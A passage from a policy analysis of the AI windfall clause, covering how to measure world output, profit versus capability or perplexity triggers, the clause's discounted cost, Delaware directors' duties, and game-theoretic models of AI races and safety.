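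The main advantage of PPP is that it does not fluctuate with exchange rates. In 2015, when the dollar was strong, world output measured in dollars fell by about 5% even though real output grew by about 3%. Suppose the United States produces a quarter of a $120 trillion world economy and the dollar rises by 10% against every other currency. GWP falls to $111.8 trillion, and a firm with $2.4 trillion of profit owes $266.4 billion, or $15.6 billion more than before. If the firm earns half its profit abroad, the stronger dollar also shrinks its profit, and it owes $244.6 billion. For a global company, the two effects largely cancel out. A contract could reduce the remaining fluctuations by averaging exchange rates over three years, as the World Bank does when it sorts countries into income groups.

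### When AI makes services nearly free

GDP counts goods and services mostly at the price people pay for them, so it could be a poor guide to how rich AI has made the world. Pichai says Google's Gemini app has a billion users, and those who use it for free add nothing directly to measured consumer spending, however helpful they find it. If AI cut the price of legal advice by 90%, people might get far more advice while the recorded output of lawyers fell.

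People would spend most of what they saved on other things, and central banks try to keep overall prices rising slowly, so total spending need not fall, but it might grow much more slowly than living standards. If AI doubled what people can consume while GWP stayed at $120 trillion because so much had become cheap, a firm with a $2.4 trillion profit would owe $250.8 billion. If statisticians valued the same consumption at the old prices, GWP would be $240 trillion and the firm would owe $21.6 billion.

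The first answer seems right for this purpose. The firm's profit and the spending it came from are both in current dollars, so the ratio still shows what share of the world's income went to one company. The value people get from free legal advice is not income they can spend on rent. The ratio would be misleading only if a contract divided profit in current dollars by output measured in an earlier year's prices.

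If growth comes mostly through falling prices, GWP will understate it, and the threshold will rise less than O'Keefe and colleagues intended, which favours the distributor. Whether this is also fair depends on whether the clause is meant to measure a firm's share of income or the world's remaining need, which cheap services would reduce.

### Who decides the figure

To settle arguments about GWP, the report proposes naming an outside body, such as the World Bank, in the contract and accepting its estimate. O'Keefe and colleagues think this would make the risk of costly disputes quite low.

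Ordinary errors in measuring GWP probably matter little. A 1% revision to a GWP of $120 trillion changes the payment of a firm in the 20% bracket by about $2.3 billion. That is less than 1% of the payment for a firm with $2.4 trillion of profit, though it is 11% for a firm that has just entered that bracket with $1.25 trillion. Even a large revision to one country's figures seldom matters much. In 2014 Nigeria updated its methods and raised its estimate of its economy by 89%, which added only about 0.3% to world output.

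The contract would have to identify one World Bank series, since the Bank publishes world output at market rates and at PPP, in current and in constant prices. It would also have to specify the date of the estimate to be used. Large companies usually publish their annual results within about two months of the end of the year, but the World Bank's first estimate of world output tends to arrive around the middle of the following year, and revisions continue for years after that. A signatory could make a provisional payment based on a forecast and settle the difference once the estimate came out. The parties could agree to ignore later revisions, or to correct for them once, after a fixed period.

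A contract meant to last for decades also has to allow for changes at the World Bank, which could alter its methods, stop publishing its world GDP series or lose its reputation for impartiality. In 2021 it ended *Doing Business*, its ranking of national business regulations, after an investigation into altered data. Its GDP figures come largely from national statistical offices, so it has less room to distort them, but they also contain those offices' mistakes. The contract could name a second body, such as the International Monetary Fund, and state when that body's estimate would be used instead.

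## Why the promise depends on profit and not on capability

A firm could instead promise to pay once it had built an AI system able to do most human work, regardless of how much that system earned. Such a condition is a *capability trigger*. O'Keefe and colleagues never compare it with their own design. Their list of ways to vary the schedule includes other financial measures but no test of what an AI system can do. Elsewhere in their work they give some of their reasons for using profit, but a reader has to infer the rest.

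### The reasons the designers give

One reason to tie the promise to profit is that O'Keefe and colleagues require any schedule to be transparent. Outsiders can check profit from a firm's accounts, which public companies must publish and have audited. Checking capability would require access to the system, an agreed way of testing it and some assurance that the firm had handed over its best version.

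A profit threshold would also be easier for a court to apply. A judge needs only two numbers to decide whether a firm's profit has passed 1% of GWP, but would probably have to choose between rival experts to decide whether a machine can do most human work.

A profit trigger also works better when the economics of AI are uncertain. O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause's value does not depend on any particular forecast about jobs, partly because a firm owes large sums only if it earns a windfall. With a capability trigger, the parties would have to set the payment in advance, without knowing how much the achievement would be worth. If they chose a single payment of $100 billion, a firm whose system earned $50 billion a year would owe two years' profit, while one whose system earned $5 trillion a year would owe 2% of one year's profit. Under the illustrative schedule, with GWP at $120 trillion,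 the first firm would owe nothing for the year and the second would owe $770.8 billion.

The remaining reason is that profit can stand in for capability. Under the 2019 definition by O'Keefe and colleagues, only a breakthrough in AI could produce a windfall, so a firm that earns that much has probably built something extraordinary. But low profit doesn't rule out a breakthrough, because a firm can make one and earn very little from it.

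### Reasons they leave unstated

An advantage of a profit trigger is that the firm usually has money when the payment is due. A capability trigger could bankrupt a developer that had built a remarkable system but not yet sold much. OpenAI was making a loss at the end of 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. To pay a $100 billion bill at the end of 2024, it would have had to borrow the money or sell shares. O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar argument in a footnote, warning that a clause based on a firm's market value could require the firm to pay in a year without profit.

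A profit trigger also means that no one has to declare a machine generally intelligent. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone applying that definition would have to decide whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, and which humans to use for comparison. The 2019 paper cites a survey with a stricter standard, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A system could meet the charter's definition years before it met the survey's.

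A lot of money can depend on whether a company has achieved AGI. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms with its investor Microsoft, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft wanted to remove the provision and OpenAI refused, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). The provision gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. If reaching a certain capability triggered a windfall clause, a signatory would instead have a reason to deny reaching it for as long as possible, because admitting it would oblige the firm to pay.

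The two companies had reportedly tried to settle the question with a profit figure. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original account, published by the news site The Information in December 2024. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, it reported, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The definition also included a capability test, according to The Decoder. The profit figure was close to the $92 billion return that Microsoft had set as a target in early 2023, which Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from court documents. The $100 billion was a cumulative total, and The Information's wording required only the ability to generate it, whereas a windfall clause counts what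 a firm has earned in one year. With GWP at $120 trillion, a firm would owe nothing on $100 billion under the illustrative schedule. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, which Willison takes to be the end of the AGI clause.

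### When profit and capability come apart

The table shows what a signatory owes under a profit trigger, depending on what it has built and what it earns.

| | Profit well above 1% of GWP | Little or no profit |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do most human work | A large sum, as the designers intended | Nothing, however many people lose their jobs |
| No such AI | A large sum, on profit from oil, chips or some other source | Nothing, as for any ordinary company |

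A developer might earn little from a powerful system because rivals with similar systems force its prices down towards cost. It might give the model away for others to run, or keep the system solely for its own research. It might spend nearly everything it takes in. Suppose a developer has revenue of $3 trillion when GWP is $120 trillion. If its costs are $600 billion, its profit is $2.4 trillion and it owes $250.8 billion. If its costs are $2.9 trillion, its profit is $100 billion and it owes nothing, although the system and its effect on employment could be the same.

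How much this matters depends on who gets the money instead. Low prices and free models share the gains with customers without any clause. But the customers who gain most may be employers who replace their staff, and the staff still lose their wages. Heavy spending passes the money to chipmakers, power companies and highly paid engineers. If those suppliers have not signed a windfall clause, a few of them could become extremely rich while the distributor receives nothing.

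Conversely, a firm could earn a windfall without any breakthrough in AI. Saudi Aramco's pre-tax profit in 2018 was about a quarter of the windfall threshold. An oil company that earned $1.5 trillion during a severe shortage, with GWP at $120 trillion, would owe $70.8 billion if it had signed, though an oil company has little reason to sign a promise about AI.

A chipmaker is a more realistic case, because it might want the goodwill of AI researchers and governments. It makes money when developers buy its chips, including when they are spending investors' money on systems that disappoint. A chipmaker with a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe the same $70.8 billion, even if neither it nor its customers had built AI that could do most human work.

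The chipmaker's owners would have become enormously rich, and the money would be as useful to poor people as money from any other source. The firm could still complain that the 2019 paper was not written with this kind of profit in mind. Failing to charge a firm whose system has put millions out of work is a more serious error than charging the chipmaker, because a translator who loses their job to a free model needs as much help as one who loses it to an expensive model.

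### What a capability trigger could do

A capability trigger could take effect before a system has done any harm. A developer can test a model before releasing it, but can calculate its annual profit only after a year of sales. By the time a firm earns 1% of GWP, its system may have been in use for years.

The firm would also be much harder to restrain by then. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with large obligations under the clause would be among the world's most powerful agents. They list ways it might escape those obligations, including bribing or threatening lawmakers, judges and witnesses. If an obligation began when a developer first built a powerful system, the distributor could try to enforce it while the developer still depended on investors and had serious rivals.

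Capability triggers could also cover organisations that don't seek profit. An army might use advanced AI to plan operations, and a nonprofit might release a model that replaces millions of workers, but neither would have a profit to divide by GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that such bodies would need another unit but don't suggest one.

A capability test would identify these organisations but would not determine what they should pay. A government could promise part of its budget. A nonprofit with no spare income might have to offer something other than money, such as access to its system or a promise to let outsiders test it.

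The main reply is that people disagree about how to measure capability, and a developer can manipulate the measurements. Even close access to a company may not settle the matter. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the AI evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

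That would be a serious problem for a contract worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The public would have to trust an evaluator's conclusion without seeing the main evidence for it, and even the evaluator might not be confident in that conclusion.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A single number might avoid some of these arguments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and help set shared safety standards.

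A language model reads text as *tokens*, which may be whole words or parts of words. If it gives each token that actually comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and if the probability is one in two, its perplexity is 2. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call *loss*.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and that loss has remained a useful measure while many other tests became obsolete.

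Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they had become better, by some concrete standard, at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had then called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up.

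Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. As Lorica summarises the objections, a limit would give developers a reason to get more out of *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. They could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

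Loss measures only how well a model learns to predict text during *pretraining*, the earlier stage of training. Lorica notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. A windfall clause triggered by perplexity, which is calculated from loss, would have treated the two models as nearly equal.

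Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in sixteen. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of one in four, and has a perplexity of 4, although both models are equally good at predicting the word. Measuring the score per letter would correct for this, but the contract would have to specify that.

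Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite and it appears incapable by this measure.

An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could also change how it divides text or train its model to predict several tokens at once. It might have good technical reasons for either change, so it could be unclear whether the change counted as cheating. Larsen and colleagues think auditors might have to read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal abilities the company had hidden. Pachocki does not propose anyone to judge such disputes.

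Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity, provided that a reasonable third party oversees it. They expect people to notice the worst cheating and improve the rules over time. That is a good answer for a safety standard that developers revise every few months, but a weaker one for a windfall clause, because changing a contract normally requires both sides to agree. A signatory that had found a way to avoid paying $250 billion would have little reason to agree to a change that made it pay.

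Perplexity also can't be used to work out how much a firm should pay. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be. A contract could require a payment at 0.7, but nobody could say whether the system would then be worth $10 billion or $10 trillion a year.

Firms can manipulate profit too, and a signatory would have strong reasons to try. But reporting low profits usually hurts a firm, because it can upset shareholders and make borrowing more expensive. A poor perplexity score need not hurt it, since customers care about what a product can do. Profit also has established accounting rules and auditors, while the rules for measuring capability are still only proposals.

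### Matching the trigger to the duty

A contract could combine the profit and capability triggers. If a firm owed money only when it had both extreme profits and a sufficiently capable system, oil companies and chipmakers could avoid being charged for profits that did not come from such a system. But every signatory with a large bill could then argue that its system fell just short of the required capability. If either condition were enough, the clause would cover firms whose powerful systems earned little, but some of those firms would owe money they did not have.

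A better combination would attach different duties to each trigger. Reaching a certain capability could require a developer to allow outside tests, pause further training or help set up the distributor, while extreme profits could require it to pay. A mistaken capability test might then cause a costly and unnecessary delay or inspection, but it would not by itself create a debt of hundreds of billions of dollars.

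Profit is a better trigger than capability for sharing money. It shows that the firm has something to share and roughly how much, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as general intelligence. If a profit trigger charges a chipmaker by mistake, that does little damage to the aim of sharing money.

Profit is a poor trigger for safety measures because it comes too late and doesn't measure how carefully a firm has behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues hope the clause will make signatories bear some of the costs their innovations impose on the public. But a firm that earns $2.4 trillion from a well-tested system owes the same $250.8 billion as one that earns that much from a dangerous system. A fine for harm, or a rule against releasing untested models, would give firms a more direct reason to be careful.

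The clause also leaves control of powerful AI in private hands. O'Keefe and colleagues say openly that it distributes profits, not control, and they would want any shares a signatory paid to be non-voting. To influence how a company used its system, a government would need other powers, preferably before the company became one of the richest in the world.

Displaced workers may also need help long before any firm has a windfall. With GWP at $120 trillion, a signatory that earned $240 billion would owe $1.2 billion. If its products had put ten million people out of work, they would get $120 each, even if the distributor gave them all the money. Unemployment insurance would suit them better, since it pays people for losing their jobs, whatever their former employer's AI supplier earns.

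## Why a distant threshold makes the promise cheap to sign

A firm that promises $488 billion a year will probably never owe the money, and if it does, the first payment may be decades away. The *expected cost* of the promise is therefore the sum owed, multiplied by the chance of owing it and discounted to today. Discounting accounts for the return the money could earn before it is due. At a 10% annual return, $100 invested now would cover a debt of $110 due in a year, so that debt costs $100 today.

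### The calculation and its error

O'Keefe and colleagues calculated the expected cost for their 2060 example, in which a signatory earns $5 trillion and owes $488.12 billion. They assumed a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning that much by 2060 and would otherwise never owe anything. If it succeeded, it would owe the same sum every year forever. They discounted at 10%, roughly the cost of capital for internet software companies.

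By this estimate, even a firm with excellent prospects would be promising only $649 million. That is about 60% more than the $414 million in cash that the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year (both figures are in 2010 dollars).

However, they discounted the payments incorrectly. They multiplied by 0.9 for each year of delay, where the standard method divides by 1.1. For $100 due in a year, the difference is only 91 cents, but it compounds over the 41 years from 2019 to 2060:

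| Value in 2019 | Multiplying by 0.9 | Dividing by 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2060 payment alone | $6.5 billion | $9.8 billion |
| All payments from 2060 onwards | $64.9 billion | $107.9 billion |
| A 1% chance of owing them | $649 million | $1.08 billion |

The standard method therefore gives about $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times Gilead's donations.

Even that estimate is probably too low. The payments are in 2010 dollars, which exclude inflation, but a company's cost of capital normally includes it. If investors expect inflation of 2%, the matching discount rate is about 7.8%, and the expected cost rises to $3.0 billion.

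However, the comparison with Gilead makes the clause look more expensive than it is. Gilead gave its $414 million in a single year, while the $1.08 billion covers every future payment. Spread evenly over all future years, the $1.08 billion comes to about $108 million a year, and the $3.0 billion to about $240 million. So the conclusion that signing was cheap in 2019 still holds after the correction, provided the 1% chance and the 2060 date were reasonable.

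### How the cost rises

The next table keeps the 10% rate and the payment of $488.12 billion a year, but varies the chance of owing it and the time until the first payment.

| First payment due in | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 years | $1.08 billion | $10.8 billion | $53.9 billion |
| 20 years | $8.0 billion | $79.8 billion | $399 billion |
| 10 years | $20.7 billion | $207 billion | $1.04 trillion |
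| 5 years | $33.3 billion | $333 billion | $1.67 trillion |

The expected cost of signing rises in proportion to the chance of a windfall, and it doubles for about every seven years closer the first payment moves. For a firm that signed at the end of 2026 with the same 1% chance of a windfall in 2060, the expected cost would be $2.1 billion, nearly twice the 2019 figure. For a firm with a 10% chance of a windfall in ten years, it would be 192 times the 2019 figure.

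The second firm would also be far more valuable. The clause takes 9.8% of the profit in every cell of the table, so a firm that expects to owe a lot also expects to keep a lot. But the benefits of signing don't grow as fast as the amount owed. The goodwill might be worth $1 billion to a large company, but it is unlikely to be worth $207 billion.

A distant threshold also makes signing more attractive because the firm gets the goodwill immediately and pays much later. It might not even have to mention the promise in its accounts. In *FHI Report*, an online discussion of the 2020 report, a commenter called Ramiro pointed out that international accounting rules don't require a company to disclose a possible debt if the chance of owing it is remote.

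O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the public can gain a lot from a clause that costs a firm little to sign, because owners and the public should discount the future differently. An investor can reasonably treat a dollar in 2060 as worth about two cents today, but a person who is destitute in 2060 will need help as much as one who is destitute now.

### What a board may promise

The expected cost also matters legally, because directors of an ordinary company must act in its best interests. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts there rarely overrule directors who act in good faith, inform themselves reasonably and have no personal stake in the decision.

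Delaware courts also expect charitable gifts to be reasonable in size, and use the tax deduction limit of 10% of taxable income as a guide. In the only Delaware case on this point, shareholders objected to a company's plan to fund a museum for its chief executive's art collection. The parties disagreed about whether the gift came to 7% of a year's net income or more than 15%. The courts let the gift stand without deciding which figure was right.

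A signatory whose profit was 2% of GWP would owe 10.45% of that profit, slightly above the guide, and one whose profit was 20% of GWP would owe 34%. A court that looked only at the year of payment might find 34% unreasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the court should instead consider what the directors could reasonably expect when they signed. In a 2007 case about the meat company Tyson Foods, a Delaware court discussed a promise of benefits to a consultant's wife after his death and said the relevant cost was the risk the company took on when it made the contract, not the amount it later paid.

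Their main analogy is with stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed now. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options to buy shares at six cents each. Earlier that year, the company had been worth about $100 million. When he used the options in 2012 and 2013, he gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been an absurd salary for the head of a $100 million company, but in 2005 nobody knew the shares would rise so much.

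The analogy with stock options helps explain how courts should value an uncertain promise, but it explains less well why a company would make one. Options reward employees for raising the share price, which also benefits shareholders. A windfall clause gives money to outsiders, so the company's directors have to justify the cost by pointing to goodwill and similar benefits.

This argument gets weaker as a windfall approaches. O'Keefe and colleagues say that signing would not breach the directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent". A board that could defend a $1 billion promise in 2019 might not be able to defend a $207 billion promise later, even if the contract was identical. The firms most likely to owe money may therefore be the least able to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that such a firm could accept smaller obligations, which would be easier to defend but would raise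 less money.

The limit may be looser for Anthropic and OpenAI because both are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, so they don't have to justify every gift by its benefit to shareholders.

Signing early also protects the clause from later challenges. Shareholders normally have three years to sue over a breach of directors' duties, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect that period to start when the firm signs. In 1986, the shipping company Seaboard signed a ten-year contract to charter vessels. A shareholder sued in 1990 and argued that each payment was a new wrong, but the court ruled that the only possible wrong was the signing. A firm that signed a windfall clause in 2027 could be fairly safe from such a lawsuit by 2031, though O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a court might depart from precedent for such an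 unusual contract.

### Cheap to sign may mean cheap to break

The small chance of a windfall could also reduce what a firm has to pay for breaking its promise. *The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, examines the question under English law. Courts there usually value a loss at the date of the breach. If the loss depends on an uncertain event, they estimate the chance of that event and award nothing if it is no more than "remote speculation".

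Suppose a signatory broke the contract decades before any windfall, for instance by selling a promising AI system to a firm not bound by the clause. On the corrected 2019 figures, full compensation would be about $1.08 billion, even if the buyer later earned trillions. A judge who thought AI profits on that scale were implausible might award nothing. Breaking the promise and paying damages could then cost the signatory less than keeping it.

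The student suggests letting a panel of experts decide the chance of a windfall, but notes that developers would want sceptics on the panel. Both sides could instead state in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation. An English court might strike that out as a penalty, and it would also undermine the directors' claim that they had promised very little. The problem should be less serious once a payment is due, because the sum can then be calculated from the firm's profit and GWP without estimating the chance of a windfall.

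### A model of racing firms

Firms might have another reason to sign if the clause made the development of AI safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a clause to an existing model of an AI race. Each firm in the model chooses how much safety to build into its system. More safety slows the firm down, and the fastest firm wins. The model uses these quantities:

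| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | The winner's safety: the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster | To be calculated |
| Δ | The winner's lead in capability, meaning speed before any safety work, over the runner-up | 0.3 |
| *e* | Enmity: how bad it is if a rival wins, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster) | 0.8 |
| τ | The share of the prize that the winner donates | Varies |
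| *d* | Donation enmity: how bad it is if the money goes to good causes, on the same scale | 0.2 |

A firm's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a firm, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If there is no clause, the winner's safety is:

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

In the example, the leader's safety is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, so the chance of disaster is 62.5%. The runner-up can try to catch up by cutting its own safety, but it stops at 0.075, where winning and losing are worth the same to it. Winning would be worth 0.075, and so would losing to a rival with a safety of 0.375, because a safe win by a rival is worth 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075. The leader can match the runner-up's score while keeping its safety 0.3 higher, at 0.375.

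A clause makes losing less painful, because some of the prize goes to causes that the loser also values. The runner-up then has less reason to cut safety, and the formula becomes:

*s* = Δ(1 − τ*d*) / (*e*(1 − τ)), again up to a maximum of 1.

The effect depends heavily on how much firms value the donations:

| Share donated (τ) | Safety if *d* = 0.2 | Safety if *d* = 0.6 | Safety if *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
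| None | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 10.45%, the schedule's average rate at 2% of GWP | 0.410 | 0.393 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.525 | 0.375 |

A firm with a donation enmity of 0.2 values a donated dollar 80% as much as one it keeps. Even then, the illustrative schedule reduces the chance of disaster only from 62.5% to 59%. A firm that cares only about its own money has a donation enmity of 1, and the clause does not make it any safer.

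Bova and colleagues make several other assumptions that favour the clause. In their model, nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster, and a disaster destroys the whole prize for everyone. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to worry that its rivals will stay out. Firms trust the winner to pay. The model has one winner and one decision about safety, whereas real developers make many such decisions over several years.

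### Signing late in the model

The legal argument favours signing early, but Bova and colleagues find that firms often have a stronger reason to sign late. In their *early* case, firms sign before they know who is ahead. When there are two firms, enmity is 0.5 and capabilities lie between 0 and 2, the firms gain from promising the entire prize if donation enmity is 0.4 or less.

In the *late* case, every firm knows every other firm's capability. The leader can then gain from some clause if donation enmity is no more than 1 / (1 + *s*), where *s* is its safety without a clause. This limit is 0.73 in the example. The leader would prefer to donate the smallest share that removes all risk of disaster, which is about 68% when *d* is 0.2. Its expected value from the race would rise from 0.375 to 0.865, because it would give up part of a prize that it would otherwise probably lose in a disaster.

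This suggests that firms would rarely want to leave a clause they had signed early, though the leader might want to renegotiate a smaller share. The exception is a leader far enough ahead to win with full safety anyway, which in the example takes a lead of 0.8 or more. The clause would cost such a firm money without making it safer, so it would have good reason to refuse or withdraw.

A board that believed the model could argue that signing late was good for shareholders, even when a windfall was close. But the argument holds only if donation enmity is low, and shareholders who want only financial returns would not accept that a donated dollar was worth 80 cents to them.

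Bova and colleagues also find that firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, for instance because it has more competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports a similar result from a different model, in which two firms decide when to race and when to pause. In that model, evenly matched firms can't sustain a permanent joint pause if the risk of disaster is low.

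In the winner-takes-all race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't make rivals wait, because they would all suffer it no matter who deploys first. Danger may therefore make firms more willing to sign an agreement without making them more careful if they fail to reach one.

More recent work supports the idea that the prize drives much of the racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers with illustrative numbers. They raced through the last stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule on research effort that bound all three stretched this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Competition for the prize explained about 65% of the difference, or 44% when Gan assumed a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan did not test a windfall clause,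 and the clause's illustrative schedule would remove only a small part of the prize. But restraint by one developer achieved much less in the model than the shared rule, which supports the requirement that everyone sign.

### Whether a clause could make racing worse

If only some firms sign, investors may prefer the others. O'Keefe and colleagues take this risk seriously because the firms most willing to share would then find it harder to raise money and win the race. In the *FHI Report* discussion, a commenter called Larks gave the example of an investment that returns 20% before tax but 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% clause payment, which is probably too little to attract investors. But the 50% rate applies only to profit above 10% of GWP. In the bracket where the clause takes 20% of profit, the same investment would return 11%, compared with 15% for a firm that had not signed.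 The signatory would be at a disadvantage, but the investment might still go ahead.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on windfall profits. Larks objects that a firm could then escape the clause by issuing new shares and using the money to buy back the old ones. Without that priority, paying in shares would not help either, since new investors would still receive a smaller part of the profits.

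Larks (2023) later raised a different objection in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*: the winning firm's chief executive might control the donations. A founder who owns 10% of a firm with a $2.4 trillion profit would have a pre-tax share of $240 billion without a clause and about $215 billion with one. If they can also direct the firm's donation, they give up about $25 billion and gain control of $251 billion. They couldn't spend it on themselves, but they could spend it on political causes, which may matter more to someone who is already very rich.

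The leaders of losing firms would be worse off too. Many probably own shares in their rivals through investment funds, so they would receive less of the winner's profit. They might also prefer the winner's shareholders getting rich to the money going to the winner's causes.

Extending the race model shows when this would matter. If the winner values donations as much as its own money, while its rivals consider them as bad as a disaster, a 50% share lowers the winner's safety from 0.375 to 0.333, using the other values from the example. If rivals dislike the donations as much as the winner keeping the money, safety stays the same. The clause therefore makes racing worse only if losers would rather the winner's owners kept the money.

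The 2020 report proposes independent distributors, so this objection does not apply if firms follow its design closely. When a commenter made this point, Larks replied that no firm had set up a legally binding trust, and that managers would probably have a lot of influence over the terms of any such trust. The report leaves room for some influence, because it would allow firms some say in the spending. Larks doubted that company boards would restrain managers much, since many technology founders hold shares with extra votes or have friends on the board.

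As a remedy, Larks proposes that all firms name the same beneficiaries in advance, for example by promising equal cash payments to everyone in the world. A losing chief executive would then know that the donated money could not fund a rival's politics. This might also lower donation enmity. In the model of Bova and colleagues, lower enmity makes firms safer and more willing to sign.

However, any arrangement between competitors could be challenged under competition law. When Ramiro suggested that AI companies could use a joint clause to insure their shareholders against a rival's victory, O'Keefe replied that this might raise antitrust problems. A clause that pays the public is easier to defend under that law than one that pays the losing firms.

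## How likely firms are to reach the thresholds

At least five firms now make annual pre-tax profits of more than 0.1% of GWP, and none is close to 1%. The table shows each firm's pre-tax profit as a share of GWP, based on its annual accounts and the IMF's GWP estimate for that year at market exchange rates (*World Economic Outlook*, 2026). Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use.

| Firm | Financial year | Pre-tax profit | Share of GWP | Owed if it had signed |
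|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2024 | About $207 billion | 0.19% | $950 million |
| Alphabet | 2025 | $159 billion | 0.13% | $410 million |
| Nvidia | To January 2026 | $141 billion | 0.12% | $230 million |
| Apple | To September 2025 | $133 billion | 0.11% | $150 million |
| Microsoft | To June 2025 | $124 billion | 0.10% | $50 million |

Together the five would have owed about $1.8 billion. Aramco's profit fell with the oil price in 2025 but stayed above the first threshold. Amazon and Meta fell short of that threshold.

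In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues found that only Aramco had passed the first threshold and that no firm in history had made profits above 1% of gross world product. On the after-tax profits they used, only Alphabet and Nvidia pass the first threshold in the years in the table, and Aramco no longer does.

The figures for 2026 are much higher. Nvidia made a pre-tax profit of $229.7 billion in the twelve months to July 2026, based on its annual accounts and the half-year results it published in August (Nvidia, 2026). That is 0.18% of the $126.3 trillion that the IMF projects for 2026 GWP. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the next quarter. It expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter after that, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If its operating margin holds, Nvidia will make about $282 billion of operating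 income and about $24 billion of investment gains in the financial year ending in January 2027, which together equal 0.24% of GWP.

Alphabet made roughly $248 billion before tax in the first nine months of 2026. About half of that, $121 billion, was operating income, which was just under the first threshold for the full year. Most of the rest was unrealized gains on its shares in other companies.

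The leading firms are on course for profits of a little under a quarter of the windfall threshold. Aramco exceeded that in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up the price of oil and the company made about $305 billion before tax, or 0.3% of GWP.

### How long growth would take

A firm's profit share rises only if its profit grows faster than the world economy. If the share is now *s* percent, profit grows at a rate *g* and GWP at a rate *w*, the number of years until the share reaches 1% is:

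ln(1 / *s*) / ln((1 + *g*) / (1 + *w*))

The table starts from a share of 0.15%. All growth rates include inflation.

| Annual growth in profit | GWP grows 5% a year | GWP grows 10% a year | GWP grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 years | Never | Never |
| 15% | 21 years | 43 years | Never |
| 30% | 9 years | 11 years | 24 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 6 years | 9 years |

Starting from 0.24%, where Nvidia may be in January, the 21 years become 16 and the nine become about seven.

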